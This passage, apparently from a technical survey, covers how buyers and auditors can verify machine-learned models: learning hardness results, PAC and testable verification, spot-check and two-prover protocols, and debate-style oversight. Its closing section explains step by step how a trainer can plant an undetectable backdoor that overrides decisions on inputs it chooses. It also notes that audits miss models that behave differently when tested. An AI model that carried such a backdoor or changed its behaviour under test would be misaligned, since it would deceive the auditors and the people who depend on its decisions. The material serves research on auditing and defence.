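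They expect ordinary image labels to be much easier to learn. The objects in a picture are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to compute something slightly correlated with that pixel, so training can build on that correlation.

Abbe and Sandon show that without the noise in the theorem, stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from carefully designed starting weights. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) relates this to rounding. Suppose each gradient is an average over b examples, computed to precision ρ. One example changes the average by roughly 1/b. If ρ is much smaller than that, a specially designed network can recover individual examples from the gradients and imitate any learning algorithm. If ρ is much larger than 1/√b, rounding hides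 even the random variation between batches, and training can do no more than an algorithm that makes statistical queries.

Recent work has removed some of the artificial conditions. The older theorems don't rule out a method that fails on some parities but learns a particular one. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent with small perturbations, applied to networks with one hidden layer, fails on every parity above a minimum size. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves, without requiring added noise, that standard stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks can't learn wave-like rules from a number of examples polynomial in n.

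The proof follows the first layer's weights. Each update adds a multiple of the current example to a unit's weights. As long as the gradient carries almost no signal, the weights move much like a random walk with no preferred direction. The cosine of the angle between the weights and the secret direction then stays around 1/√n, or 0.01 for n = 10,000, so the network never starts to learn.

For other rules that depend on a single direction, the difficulty depends on the information exponent k, the lowest degree at which a polynomial in that direction correlates with the rule. Barzilai and Shamir show that for k ≥ 2, training takes at least about n^(k−1) examples, where n is the input dimension. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, that is a million examples. Beneventano puts typical image datasets at 10,000 to a million examples with about 1,000 input dimensions, so k = 3 is already near the practical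 limit.

These results don't rule out a protocol, because an honest prover can use any efficient algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination for noiseless parities. But they show that a seller who relies on gradient descent may get a useless model even when the class contains a perfect one.

### When training provably succeeds

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, prove that gradient descent reaches Opt + ε in one important case. The trained network has two layers of ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and the total itself otherwise. They compare it with smaller two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The theorem makes no assumption about the labels and almost none about the inputs.

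The trained network must have many more units than the networks it is compared with. With enough random units, a good network lies close to every point that training passes through, so a downhill direction always exists. For two-layer networks, the number of examples needed grows roughly as p²/ε², where p is the number of hidden units in the smaller network. It depends only logarithmically on the size of the trained network.

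For three-layer networks, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reach (1 + γ)·Opt + ε, where γ is any constant up to 1/4, so α in PAC verification is slightly above 1. Their training method for this case also adds a penalty on large weights and some random perturbations that people don't use in practice.

The two-layer theorem requires too many examples to be practical. It applies only when ε is below a limit that shrinks as p grows, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues suggest a value of about 10⁴ for one constant in the proof. Even with p = 10 and a single output, these conditions imply at least 10²⁰ examples.

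The theorem also measures loss differently, using losses such as squared error because they change smoothly with the weights. A model that predicts numbers between 0 and 1 with an average squared error of 0.10 may still mislabel up to 40% of examples, since the squared error on a mislabeled example can be as low as 0.25. A near-optimal squared error therefore doesn't guarantee a near-optimal rate of mistakes.

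The positive theorem doesn't contradict the hardness of halfspaces because its bounds get worse as the competing networks get steeper. A sigmoid with larger weights rises more steeply and comes to resemble a threshold. Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that learning one sigmoid with polynomially large weights is as hard as learning a halfspace to a polynomially small error. They also don't give a polynomial bound for competing networks with ReLU units.

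A seller could use such a theorem to promise that a large network does about as well as the best smooth network of a certain smaller size. The theorem gives an honest prover a way to train the large network, but it doesn't give a buyer a way to check a dishonest prover, so the seller would still need to prove that training had gone as the theorem predicts.

### Halfspaces with known input distributions

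Learning becomes easier if the inputs follow a known distribution. The usual choice is the standard Gaussian, where each of the n numbers independently follows a bell curve. In 2008, Kalai and colleagues showed how to learn halfspaces for such inputs by fitting a polynomial. Write the labels as +1 and −1. The method works because of three facts:

1. A halfspace that mislabels a fraction Opt of the examples is off by 2 on each of them, so its average absolute error is 2·Opt.
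2. For Gaussian inputs, a polynomial of degree about 1/ε² comes within ε of any halfspace on average. The best polynomial of that degree therefore has average error at most 2·Opt + ε, and linear programming can find a polynomial that does about as well.
3. To turn the polynomial into a rule, the learner picks a cutoff at random between −1 and 1 and outputs the label +1 wherever the polynomial exceeds it. The chance of mislabeling an example is at most half the polynomial's error there, so the expected loss is at most Opt + ε/2.

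A polynomial of degree 1/ε² in n variables has about n^(1/ε²) coefficients, and the running time grows in the same way. For any fixed ε this is polynomial in n, but it grows quickly as ε shrinks. With n = 100, and ignoring constants, there are about 5·10¹⁴ coefficients for ε = 0.3 and about 10⁵⁹ for ε = 0.1.

A much faster algorithm is unlikely. Under the same lattice assumption, Tiegel proves that the exponent in the running time must grow almost as fast as 1/ε², even for Gaussian inputs. Double efficiency requires running times polynomial in 1/ε, so under this assumption halfspaces have no doubly efficient protocol for Gaussian inputs either. A protocol could still be efficient for a fixed ε.

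Later work extends the method but needs roughly the same resources. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) achieves about the same running time for a wider family of single-peaked distributions whose tails fall off as fast as a Gaussian's. The hypothesis it produces is also robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its label. A user can check this robustness even if an untrusted company did the training, but still has to trust that the error is close to Opt. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) adds differential privacy and shows that moderate privacy doesn't change the order of growth of the number of examples needed.

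The relaxed target allows a larger reduction in running time. Racca and colleagues note that, for Gaussian inputs, learners can reach C·Opt + ε, for some constant C, in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (2025) extends guarantees of this kind to single units with any activation function that never decreases.

Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, reach an error of (1 + c)·Opt + ε, where c can be as small as the user likes. The inputs need only be smooth relative to a Gaussian, meaning that events rare under the Gaussian must also be rare among the inputs. For example, the inputs could be a tenth of a Gaussian population, selected by a clinic using any criteria. The algorithm cuts the space into thin strips where the inputs look roughly Gaussian in the remaining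 directions, then applies polynomial methods to each strip.

The exponent of n now depends on c instead of ε. It is of order 1/c² for one halfspace and about k⁵/c⁴ for an arbitrary combination of k halfspaces, for which the previous bound was exponential in (k/c)⁴. If a buyer accepts a model with loss 0.20 under such a guarantee, with ε = 0.05 and c = 0.1, Opt must be at least 0.136, compared with 0.15 for the exact target. But the exponent is of order 100 at that value of c, which is no more practical than before.

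The table summarizes the results for a single halfspace, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Inputs | Target | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution, Opt = 0 | ε | polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| Any distribution | Opt + ε | not polynomial, if lattice problems are hard |
| Gaussian | Opt + ε | n^(1/ε²) |
| Smooth relative to a Gaussian | (1 + c)·Opt + ε | n^(1/c²), times a factor that grows slightly faster than any power of 1/ε |
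| Gaussian | C·Opt + ε | polynomial in n and 1/ε |

### Testable learning

A learner that assumes Gaussian inputs may fail without warning if the assumption is wrong. Testing the assumption directly in total variation distance is impossible, as it is for continuous distributions in general. Testable learning, a framework from 2023, avoids this obstacle. Bun and colleagues describe it with two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

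- If the learner outputs a hypothesis, its loss is at most Opt + ε, whatever the distribution of the inputs.
- If the inputs do follow the assumed distribution, the learner outputs a hypothesis and doesn't reject.

The learner may accept inputs that aren't Gaussian, as long as the difference doesn't harm the result. It typically checks the moments of the data, the averages of products such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃. If the moments up to a given degree are close to their Gaussian values, it fits a polynomial. Otherwise it rejects. For n = 100, there are 5,150 moments up to degree 2 and about 4.6 million up to degree 4.

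The check is enough because of sandwiching polynomials. For any halfspace f, there are two low-degree polynomials, one never above f and the other never below it, whose average difference is at most ε on Gaussian inputs. The average of a low-degree polynomial depends only on the low-degree moments of the inputs. If the real data's moments match the Gaussian's, the two polynomials are also close on average on the real data, and f, which lies between them, is close to both. The polynomial fit therefore works as well as it would on Gaussian inputs.

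Bun and colleagues report that halfspaces are testably learnable in time n^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, for Gaussian inputs and for uniformly random bit strings. Learning them without the check takes about the same time. For decision trees of size s on uniformly random bits, the time for testable learning is n^(O(log(s/ε))), which grows much more slowly as ε shrinks. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a testable version of their algorithm for combinations of k halfspaces, again with the target (1 + c)·Opt + ε.

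Testable PAC verification relates to testable learning as ordinary PAC verification relates to agnostic learning. Running both the prover and the verifier of a doubly efficient testable protocol gives an efficient testable learner. Tiegel's lower bound for halfspaces with Gaussian inputs therefore also applies to these protocols.

A hospital can also use a testable learner without a prover. It either gets a near-optimal rule or finds out that its patient data doesn't fit the assumption. Real patient data would often fail the check, since many measurements are skewed or related to one another, and the hospital can't infer from a rejection how good a model might be.

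### A network with a billion weights

The VC dimension of a halfspace is n + 1, the number of its adjustable values (n weights and a cutoff). A neural network's VC dimension also grows with its number of weights, and can exceed that number if the network has several layers. Shattering d inputs takes 2^d different rules, so the VC dimension is limited by the number of rules the network can express. A network with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, can express at most 2^(16,000,000,000) rules, so its VC dimension is at most 16 billion.

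The table compares learning with the order of the lower bound that Mutreja and Shafer proved for verification. It uses ε = 0.01 and leaves out constants.

| | d = 1 billion | d = 16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, d/ε² | 10 trillion examples | 160 trillion examples |
| Verifying, at least √d/ε² | 320 million examples | 1.3 billion examples |
| Largest possible saving, √d | 32,000 times | 126,000 times |

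With the explicit constant from the proof, the lower bound for d = 1 billion is about 1.55 million examples. No known doubly efficient protocol for neural networks comes close to this minimum. For arbitrary distributions, the hardness of halfspaces rules out such protocols for neural networks altogether.

The figures for learning are far higher than real networks need. The formula d/ε² gives the number of examples needed for the worst possible distribution, where the labels might follow any of an enormous number of patterns. Real labels usually follow much simpler patterns. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that practical networks often have many more weights than training examples, and their theorem shows how such networks can still learn. If a small smooth network predicts the labels well, the number of examples needed to train a larger network depends mainly on the small one, however large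 the trained network is.

Having more weights than training examples does not guarantee success. Abbe and Sandon's network had about 55,000 weights and was trained on 1,000 images, but it learned nothing that carried over to new images. The number of examples needed depends on the pattern in the labels as well as on the network.

If a seller trains a good billion-weight network on a million images, a buyer who needed 320 million examples to verify it would use 320 times as much data as the seller. Verification uses 32,000 times less data only when compared with a learner that draws 10 trillion examples, which nobody does.

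The verifier won't necessarily need fewer examples when the learner does. The learner has found a model that works well, but the verifier must also establish that no other setting of the billion weights works much better. That requires ruling out patterns that gradient descent would never find, including waves and parities. Complexity measures that take the input distribution into account may not help much. Large networks can fit random labels on their whole training set, so their Rademacher complexity stays high at that sample size, and the lower bound of Bun and colleagues for testable protocols depends on that complexity.

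A buyer can choose a more modest benchmark, such as the best small smooth network or the output of a named training algorithm. The number of examples then depends on the benchmark instead of the model's billion weights. But the buyer still has to measure the offered model's loss, which takes about 18,000 examples for an accuracy of 0.01. If training took a million examples, even an ideal protocol would reduce the number by a factor of only about 50.

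## Verifying claims about a model's scores

An auditor can check a claim such as "this model gives harmless answers to 92% of questions" by grading the answers to a random sample of questions. This works for any model, including a neural network that nobody can prove near-optimal, because the claim doesn't involve Opt or a hypothesis class. The obstacle is the amount of work grading takes. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a rate to within 0.01 takes about 18,000 graded answers, and a single grade may require an expert's time or a laboratory experiment.

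Couteau and colleagues show how the model's owner, acting as the prover, can do most of the grading without the auditor having to trust the owner. They count the inputs drawn from D separately from the inputs graded, where grading means running the model on an input and scoring the output.

### Spot checks on the owner's grades

No sample can confirm that a rate is exactly 92%, so the parties agree on two tolerances. An honest owner should pass if the true rate is within ε_c of the claim, and the auditor should reject if the true rate is more than ε_f away. Either verdict is acceptable in between. The sample size needed depends on the gap, g = ε_f − ε_c. For example, with ε_c = 0.01 and ε_f = 0.03, a true rate between 91% and 93% should pass, a rate below 89% or above 95% should fail, and g = 0.02.

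The simplest protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor draws 8·ln(2/δ)/g² fresh inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and sends back the grades.
3. The auditor rejects if the share of harmless answers among these grades differs from the claim by more than ε_c + g/2.
4. The auditor picks 4·ln(1/δ)/g of the inputs at random and grades the model's answers itself. It rejects if any of its grades differs from the owner's.

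With δ = 0.025, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5%. For g = 0.02, the owner grades about 88,000 answers and the auditor about 740.

If the true rate is below 89%, the rate in the sample is very likely below 89.5%. The owner has to report at least 90% to pass step 3, so at least 0.5% of its grades, or about 440, must then be false. Checking 740 grades at random has a 97.5% chance of finding a false one.

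The owner's help reduces the number of answers the auditor must grade from 18,000 to 740. Both figures are conservative, because they allow for any rate, and results vary less when the rate is near 90%. A tighter calculation for this claim gives about 2,400 answers without help and 230 with it. The advantage grows as g shrinks, because the number of answers grows like 1/g² without help and like 1/g with it.

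Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of answers each party grades cannot be of a smaller order. An auditor who grades far fewer than 1/g answers will probably miss all the false grades. Together, the parties must grade on the order of 1/g² answers, because otherwise one person could play both parts and estimate the rate from less data than estimation requires. The honest owner therefore grades about as many answers as a lone auditor would have to, whereas the honest provers in Herman and Rothblum's lower bounds need far more data than a tester. An honest owner always faces some risk of rejection, because a true claim can still produce a very unlucky sample.

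Many common claims can be stated in terms of rates like this one. Accuracy is a single rate. Demographic parity, which requires two groups to receive favorable decisions equally often, compares two ratios and so uses four rates. Equalized odds, which compares the groups separately for each true label, uses eight. An average rating is also a rate, namely how often the rating reaches a threshold chosen at random. Claims about small groups require more precise estimates. If a group makes up 1% of the population, an error of 0.001 in the share of people who both belong to the group and receive a favorable decision changes the group's rate of favorable decisions by 10 percentage points.

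### Why the auditor still needs fresh inputs

The auditor grades only 740 answers but has to collect all 88,000 inputs. Couteau and colleagues prove that, however long the parties interact, the auditor must collect at least on the order of 1/g² inputs unless the rate is close to 0 or 1.

Suppose two hospitals use the same model, but their patients ask different mixtures of questions. The model answers 91% of the questions harmlessly at the first hospital and slightly under 89% at the second. A dishonest owner at the second hospital can act just as an honest owner at the first would, so only the auditor's own sample of questions differs between the two cases. Even with unlimited grading, the auditor would need to sample about 2,400 questions to tell a rate of 91% from one of 89%. The owner can't reduce this number, because the auditor has no reason to trust the owner's claims about which questions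 patients ask.

The exception covers claims such as "the model never gives a harmful answer". An auditor can draw 150 questions, grade the answers, and accept the claim only if none is harmful. If more than 2% of the model's answers are harmful, this test detects it with probability 95%. The number of questions needed is already of order 1/g, with no help from the owner. But a model that gives harmful answers to one question in a thousand would still fail about 14% of the time.

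### Synthetic inputs from a shared generator

The auditor can avoid collecting real inputs if both parties use the same generator of synthetic ones, such as a program that writes patients' questions. The generator turns a random string, called a seed, into an input, and the same seed always gives the same input. If the auditor chooses the seeds at random, it knows the sample is representative without looking at most of it. It has to generate only the inputs it checks, so for g = 0.02 it generates about 740 instead of collecting 88,000.

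A shared generator also lets many auditors reuse the owner's work. The parties first fix the model, the generator and the grading rules. A later public event that nobody can control, such as a lottery draw, determines the seeds. Otherwise the owner could learn the inputs in advance and train the model on them. One sample can support many claims, since the number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. For 100 claims and g = 0.02, it takes about 180,000 inputs, twice as many as for a single claim. Each auditor still has to keep its choice of spot checks secret until the owner has committed to its grades. Auditors could share a sample of real inputs in this way only if they all trusted whoever collected it.

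However, the result applies only to synthetic questions. If the synthetic distribution is within total variation distance τ of the real one, the overall rates differ by at most τ. But the rate within a group that makes up a share β of the synthetic population can differ by up to 2τ/(β − τ). With τ = 0.01, that is 4 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 50 points for one that makes up 5%. The protocols don't establish τ, and Couteau and colleagues warn that estimating it may itself require many real samples.

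### When the graders disagree

Spot checks work only if an honest owner and the auditor give each answer the same grade. Couteau and colleagues note that disagreement over grades is especially common in evaluations of safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness. If their graders disagree about only 0.5% of answers, all 740 checks will match only about 2% of the time, so the auditor will nearly always reject an honest owner.

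The remedy is to count mismatches and tolerate a few. Let κ be the largest share of answers about which the graders may disagree. An honest owner causes mismatches at a rate of at most κ. If an owner's claim is false, the rate it reports is off by at least g according to its own graders. Disagreement between graders can offset at most κ of this error, so mismatches occur at a rate of at least g − κ. With g = 0.02 and κ = 0.005, the two bounds are 0.5% and 1.5%, and the auditor accepts if at most 1% of its checks are mismatches.

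The number of answers each party must grade depends on the distance between these two rates, η = g − 2κ. The owner grades on the order of 1/η² answers and the auditor on the order of g/η². For the example, with a 5% chance of error, the explicit formulas give 1.75 million answers for the owner and 26,000 for the auditor. An auditor working alone would need about 74,000 by Hoeffding's inequality, but only about 10,000 by the sharper calculation for rates near 90%. The protocol may therefore save the auditor no grading in this example, although it does when g is small enough and κ shrinks in proportion to g.

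When 2κ exceeds g, no protocol can work in general, however many answers the parties grade. The owner's true rate could be κ above or below the auditor's, and the auditor can't observe anything that would tell the two cases apart. If graders may disagree about 5% of answers, the auditor can therefore verify only claims with a gap of at least 10 percentage points. The auditor also has to know κ in advance, because the protocol doesn't test it. The protocol verifies the rate that the owner's graders would find.

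For ratings between 0 and 1, the auditor counts a mismatch with probability equal to the difference between the two ratings. For example, ratings of 0.7 and 0.6 count as a mismatch 10% of the time. If the graders often differ by small amounts, it is better to ignore small differences. Couteau and colleagues calculate that doing so cuts the amount of grading the auditor has to do about twentyfold in an example where ratings may differ by up to 0.1 on every answer.

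In this protocol, the owner sends only the total of the grades instead of the full list, and the auditor tests that total with a halving procedure from 2024. The owner states the totals for the two halves of the sample, which must add up to the stated total, before it learns which half the auditor will follow. The auditor follows one at random, asks for the totals of its two halves, and continues until a single answer is left, which the auditor grades. If the owner overstates the total by 0.5% of the sample, a random path ends at a false grade at least 0.5% of the time, just as a spot check would. Sending only the total shortens the messages when g is very small, but it saves little at g = 0.02, where the full list of 88,000 yes-or-no grades fits in 11 kilobytes.

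Couteau and colleagues prove these results but have not run the protocols on real models. They assume that the owner fixes the model before the auditor draws the inputs. The guarantee does not cover an owner who changes the model afterwards or a model that behaves differently when tested.

### Two competing provers

If two rival companies each defend their own model, the auditor may need to find the correct answer for only one input. *Refereed Learning* studies a verifier who must pick the more accurate of two models with the help of two provers, at least one of them honest. Its motivating example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction can mean making and purifying the proteins, then imaging them with an electron microscope.

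The verifier sends the same random inputs to both provers and asks for the true labels. While the provers agree, the verifier can believe them, since one of them is honest. The first time they disagree, the verifier performs the experiment itself to find the true label. This shows which prover lied, and the verifier then uses only the other prover's labels. At the end, it picks the model that made fewer mistakes.

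The table compares the resources needed for g = 0.02 with a 5% chance of error, using Hoeffding's inequality and assuming that graders agree. In the last row, the verifier picks a model whose loss is within 0.02 of the better one's.

| Method | Inputs the verifier collects or generates | Answers each prover grades | Answers the verifier grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 18,000 | – | 18,000 |
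| One prover, real inputs | 88,000 | 88,000 | 740 |
| One prover, shared generator | 740 | 88,000 | 740 |
| Two provers, comparing two models | 88,000 | 88,000 | at most 1 |

No company could afford 88,000 protein experiments, but the provers can avoid most of them by testing only the inputs on which the models disagree. Where the models agree, they are equally right or wrong. If the labels are yes or no and one model makes at least 1.5 times as many mistakes as the other, the worse model is wrong on at least 60% of the disagreements, and testing 150 of them is enough to identify it with 95% confidence. If the models disagree on 2% of inputs, the verifier has to draw about 9,000 inputs to find 150 disagreements. If they disagree on less than 2%, their losses differ by less than 0.02, and it matters little which one the verifier picks. In general, the provers need on the order of 1 + 1/ε²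 labels to find a model whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the lower of the two losses, plus η, however small η is.

Sometimes it matters which of two models is better even if they differ on only one input in a billion. Random sampling would take far too long to find such inputs, so the verifier uses another halving procedure. One prover states the total probability of the inputs on which the models disagree, and the totals for the two halves of the input space, which must add up to it. If the first total is false, the total for at least one half is false too, and the honest rival points to that half. The same step is then repeated on that half. For inputs of 100 bits, 100 halvings lead to a single input, which the verifier checks. With only one prover, the verifier would have to choose halves at random and would rarely find a small lie.

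Once the verifier can check totals, it can draw random disagreements. It picks a random number p between 0 and 1, lists the disagreements in a fixed order, and asks the provers which one brings the running total past a fraction p of the whole. This lets it choose a model whose loss is at most (1 + ε) times the lower loss, with no added error η. It still has to determine only one label or other disputed value. For losses that measure how far off a prediction is, not just whether it is wrong, the factor is 3 + ε.

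This precision may require the provers to go through all 2^100 inputs. *Refereed Learning* uses satisfiability to show why no general method is likely to avoid this. For a logical formula φ, one model outputs 1 exactly when φ is true and φ's first variable is true, and the other outputs 1 exactly when φ is true and that variable is false. A coin toss decides which model gives the true labels. If φ has no satisfying assignment, both models always output 0, so the verifier can only guess which one was chosen. Otherwise the models differ, only the chosen one has zero loss, and the verifier must usually identify it. Provers that were always fast would therefore give a fast way to decide satisfiability. The provers can be efficient for special classes, for example when both models depend on only a few known input bits.

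The verifier must be able to choose which input to test. A verifier with only random labeled examples is still subject to the lower bound of order 1/η discussed under query delegation. For example, if the models differ on a single input that occurs with probability 0.001, the verifier needs about 3,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing that input. The same bound applies to a verifier that can test any input but knows the input distribution only through samples. To remove the dependence on η entirely, the verifier must also be able to look up the probability of any given input.

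The guarantee covers only the two models being compared, so if both are poor, the verifier gets the less poor one. It also requires one prover to be honest, but *Refereed Learning* suggests that companies with opposing interests may be enough. For example, after the verifier dismisses one prover as a liar, it can still ask that prover to point out any false answers from the other, though this takes one more test. A related protocol for checking computations whose every step is specified is already used commercially with competing provers. The protocols for comparing models have been proved in theory but not tested on real models.

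### Verifying data attribution

Some claims about a trained model, such as those made in data attribution, require a comparison with the best possible answer. A company could score each training example by its contribution to the model's behavior, then use the scores to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. One can test the scores by retraining the model on a random subset of the data and comparing its behavior with the behavior predicted from the scores for that subset.

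Computing accurate scores takes many retrainings. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* cites a 2022 study that trained three million small image networks to compute scores for one dataset. The people waiting to be paid can't train that many networks, but they can measure the error of the company's scores with about 1/ε² retrainings, regardless of the dataset's size.

A low error doesn't show that a company reported its scores honestly. The company could compute the best scores and then halve them all, which would halve its payments. The mean squared error might then be 0.22, which looks acceptable to anyone who doesn't know that the best scores have an error of 0.022. This is the problem of the unknown Opt again, so the paper adapts PAC verification to it, with all possible sets of scores as the hypothesis class.

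In this case, the verifier can estimate Opt without finding the best scores. Saunshi and colleagues published an algorithm in 2022 that does so with about 1/ε³ retrainings, again regardless of dataset size. The verifier could run it alone and compare the result with the error of the proposed scores. To reduce the verifier's work, the paper adds one exchange of messages, so that the prover does these retrainings and the verifier only spot-checks them. Spot checks can miss a few false results, so the proof also has to show that the estimate of Opt stays accurate when a few results are wrong. For ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, spot-checking reduces the verifier's retrainings from 8,000 to 400.

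The guarantee covers only the total error, so a company could still cheat individuals. If the random subsets include each example with probability 1/2, changing the best scores by Δ₁, …, Δ_N raises the mean squared error by the sum of the Δᵢ². With 50,000 examples and ε = 0.05, a company could therefore change every score by 0.001 and still pass. If the behavior is a number between −1 and 1, the squares of the best scores add up to at most 1, so a typical score is no larger than about 0.0045. A change of 0.001 could then noticeably affect what someone is paid.

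The paper lists a definition and two protocols with proofs as its contributions. The large retraining runs it describes come from earlier work on computing attributions and don't measure how well verification works.

### Consulting human judgment sparingly

Researchers proposed debate as a method for AI safety in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who may be human. Like refereed learning, debate relies on one of the two being truthful. It also requires them to be equally capable, since an honest system may fail to find the flaw in a stronger opponent's argument. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask when a single prover is enough.

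Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model that writes long legal contracts. To train it, people need to judge whether each contract is sound, but reading every passage would take too long. They model the full check as a program that sometimes consults an oracle, a black box such as a human expert or a large database. The prover runs the whole program, and the verifier wants to confirm the result while consulting the oracle only a few times. Ordinary delegated computation, such as GKR, can't do this because it requires a complete description of every step, and nobody can write out human judgment as a circuit.

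No protocol can do this for every program. If the result depends on every single answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the program is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. When no question depends on an earlier answer, their protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the program and records every question to the oracle, with its answer.
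2. The parties use an interactive proof of proximity to establish that the program accepts, given this record. The verifier needs to see only a few entries.
3. The prover sends those entries. The verifier puts each question to the human expert and compares the answers.
4. The parties use a doubly efficient proof to confirm that these are the questions the program should have asked.

The verifier consults the expert about 1/ε times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose the program queries the expert on each of 10,000 passages and accepts the contract if at least 95% are sound. If 98% are sound, changing 1% of the answers can't alter the result, so ε can be 0.01 and about 100 human judgments could replace 10,000.

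The saving disappears if the contract is acceptable only when every passage is sound, as might be the case if one bad clause could ruin a client, because a single changed answer is then enough to reverse the result. Chen and colleagues suggest making programs robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but that doesn't help here. With five people per passage there are 50,000 answers, and changing three of them is enough to reverse the verdict on one passage, and therefore on the whole contract. So ε would have to be below 3/50,000, which requires about 17,000 human judgments, more than the 10,000 needed to ask one person about every passage.

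Protocols are harder to design when later questions depend on earlier answers, because a dishonest prover could adjust the record as it goes. Chen and colleagues have the prover send a short checksum of each stage of the record at the start. The number of human judgments then grows to about k/ε, where k is the number of stages, but stays at about 1/ε if the protocol only has to be secure against provers that run in polynomial time.

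They also show that if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a single query is enough even when the program isn't robust, again provided that a cheating prover runs in polynomial time. There is a standard way to extend a database to such a polynomial, but none is known for human judgment. Like the protocols of Couteau and colleagues, these results are theoretical, and nobody has yet used them to train or check a real model.

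## What a guarantee on average error leaves uncovered

Suppose someone did find an efficient protocol for large neural networks, and a hospital used it when buying a diagnostic model. The hospital would then know that, with high probability, L_D(h) ≤ Opt + ε, which bounds the model's average error over D. This guarantee depends on four assumptions: that future patients follow the same distribution, that the hospital's sample consists of independent draws from it, that someone can tell whether a prediction was right, and that the model behaves the same on test cases as on real ones.

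### Assumptions about the data and the loss

A certificate checked against the hospital's own patients applies to its patient population at the time of the check. If the population later changes from D to D′, at total variation distance τ, the model's loss may rise by as much as τ while the loss of some other rule falls by as much as τ. The guarantee then weakens to L_D′(h) ≤ Opt′ + ε + 2τ, where Opt′ is the lowest loss in H under D′. With ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.10, the model could be up to 25 percentage points worse than the best rule in H. The hospital can repeat the check on new patients, but it needs new examples each time.

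Independence fails when the same patient appears in the records more than once. This can make a verifier reject an honest seller, because identity tests count coincidences. In the earlier example with 20,000 equally likely cells, 2,000 independent examples would produce about 100 coincidences on average. If those examples were 1,000 patients recorded twice each, they would produce about 1,100.

Systems that act in many steps create another kind of dependence, because each action affects the next input. A model that errs independently on 1% of steps gets through 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. After a mistake, it may face situations that were rare in the sample.

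The loss L_D(h) requires a correct label for every input, but graders can disagree about the label, which already limits simple checks of a model's scores. The loss also counts all mistakes equally. A buyer can weight mistakes by the harm they do, but this takes more data. If the worst mistake counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, Hoeffding's inequality requires a million times as many examples for the same absolute accuracy.

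### Failing on every input in a rare group

Even if all four assumptions hold, an ε-good model can be wrong on every member of a group. Suppose the group is a set R of inputs with probability β < ε. If we change the best rule in H so that it is wrong everywhere on R, its loss rises by at most β and is still within ε of Opt.

For example, suppose 1% of a hospital's 100,000 patients have a rare blood disorder. The best rule has loss 0.15 overall and misdiagnoses 10% of this group. A second rule agrees with it on everyone else but misdiagnoses the whole group. The second rule's loss is 0.15 + 0.01 · 0.90 = 0.159, well within ε = 0.05 of the best, although it misdiagnoses 1,000 of these patients instead of 100. To exclude it, the hospital would need ε below 0.009. The number of examples needed grows at least like 1/ε², so the hospital would need about 31 times as many. If the disorder affected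 one patient in 10,000, it would need roughly 300,000 times as many.

If the hospital knows which group to worry about, it can find the failure by testing a few patients from that group. It can't do this for groups that nobody has thought of. A tester needs about 3 million examples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one input from a set with probability one in a million, and a single error in that set looks like any other error. But if a model answers a billion questions a day, about 1,000 of them fall in the set.

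### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Accidental failures of this kind happen only as often as the rare inputs occur, but an attacker can choose the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that would let it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, without the bank noticing.

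Their first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key, which lets its holder sign any message, and a public key, which lets anyone check a signature. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message. The company builds the backdoor in three steps:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier and treats each input as two parts, a message m and some less important details z, such as the last digits of the loan amount.
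2. It adds a circuit to the network that uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m.
3. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the network answers as before.

To backdoor an application, the company replaces z with a signature of m. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient procedure without the secret key can find an input on which the original and backdoored networks differ, even with access to all the weights.

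A held-out sample, a search for suspicious inputs and a PAC verification protocol will therefore all give practically the same results for both networks. The PAC guarantee still holds, because the backdoored network has almost exactly the same loss under D as the original, but the guarantee doesn't cover an input that someone with the secret key has constructed. The same reasoning applies to certificates of robustness, because a network on which every input has a misclassified input nearby can be impossible to distinguish efficiently from a network on which no input does.

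Someone who reads the weights may still notice a circuit for checking signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor from such a reader too, but it works only for particular kinds of network. In one kind, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a random Gaussian vector, and training adjusts only how the network combines these units. The company instead draws the vectors g from a distribution that looks Gaussian but lies in thin parallel sheets, much like the data in Tiegel's proof that halfspaces are hard to learn. Detecting the sheets is as hard as certain lattice problems. Adding one secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses the sign of every unit and therefore the network's decision.

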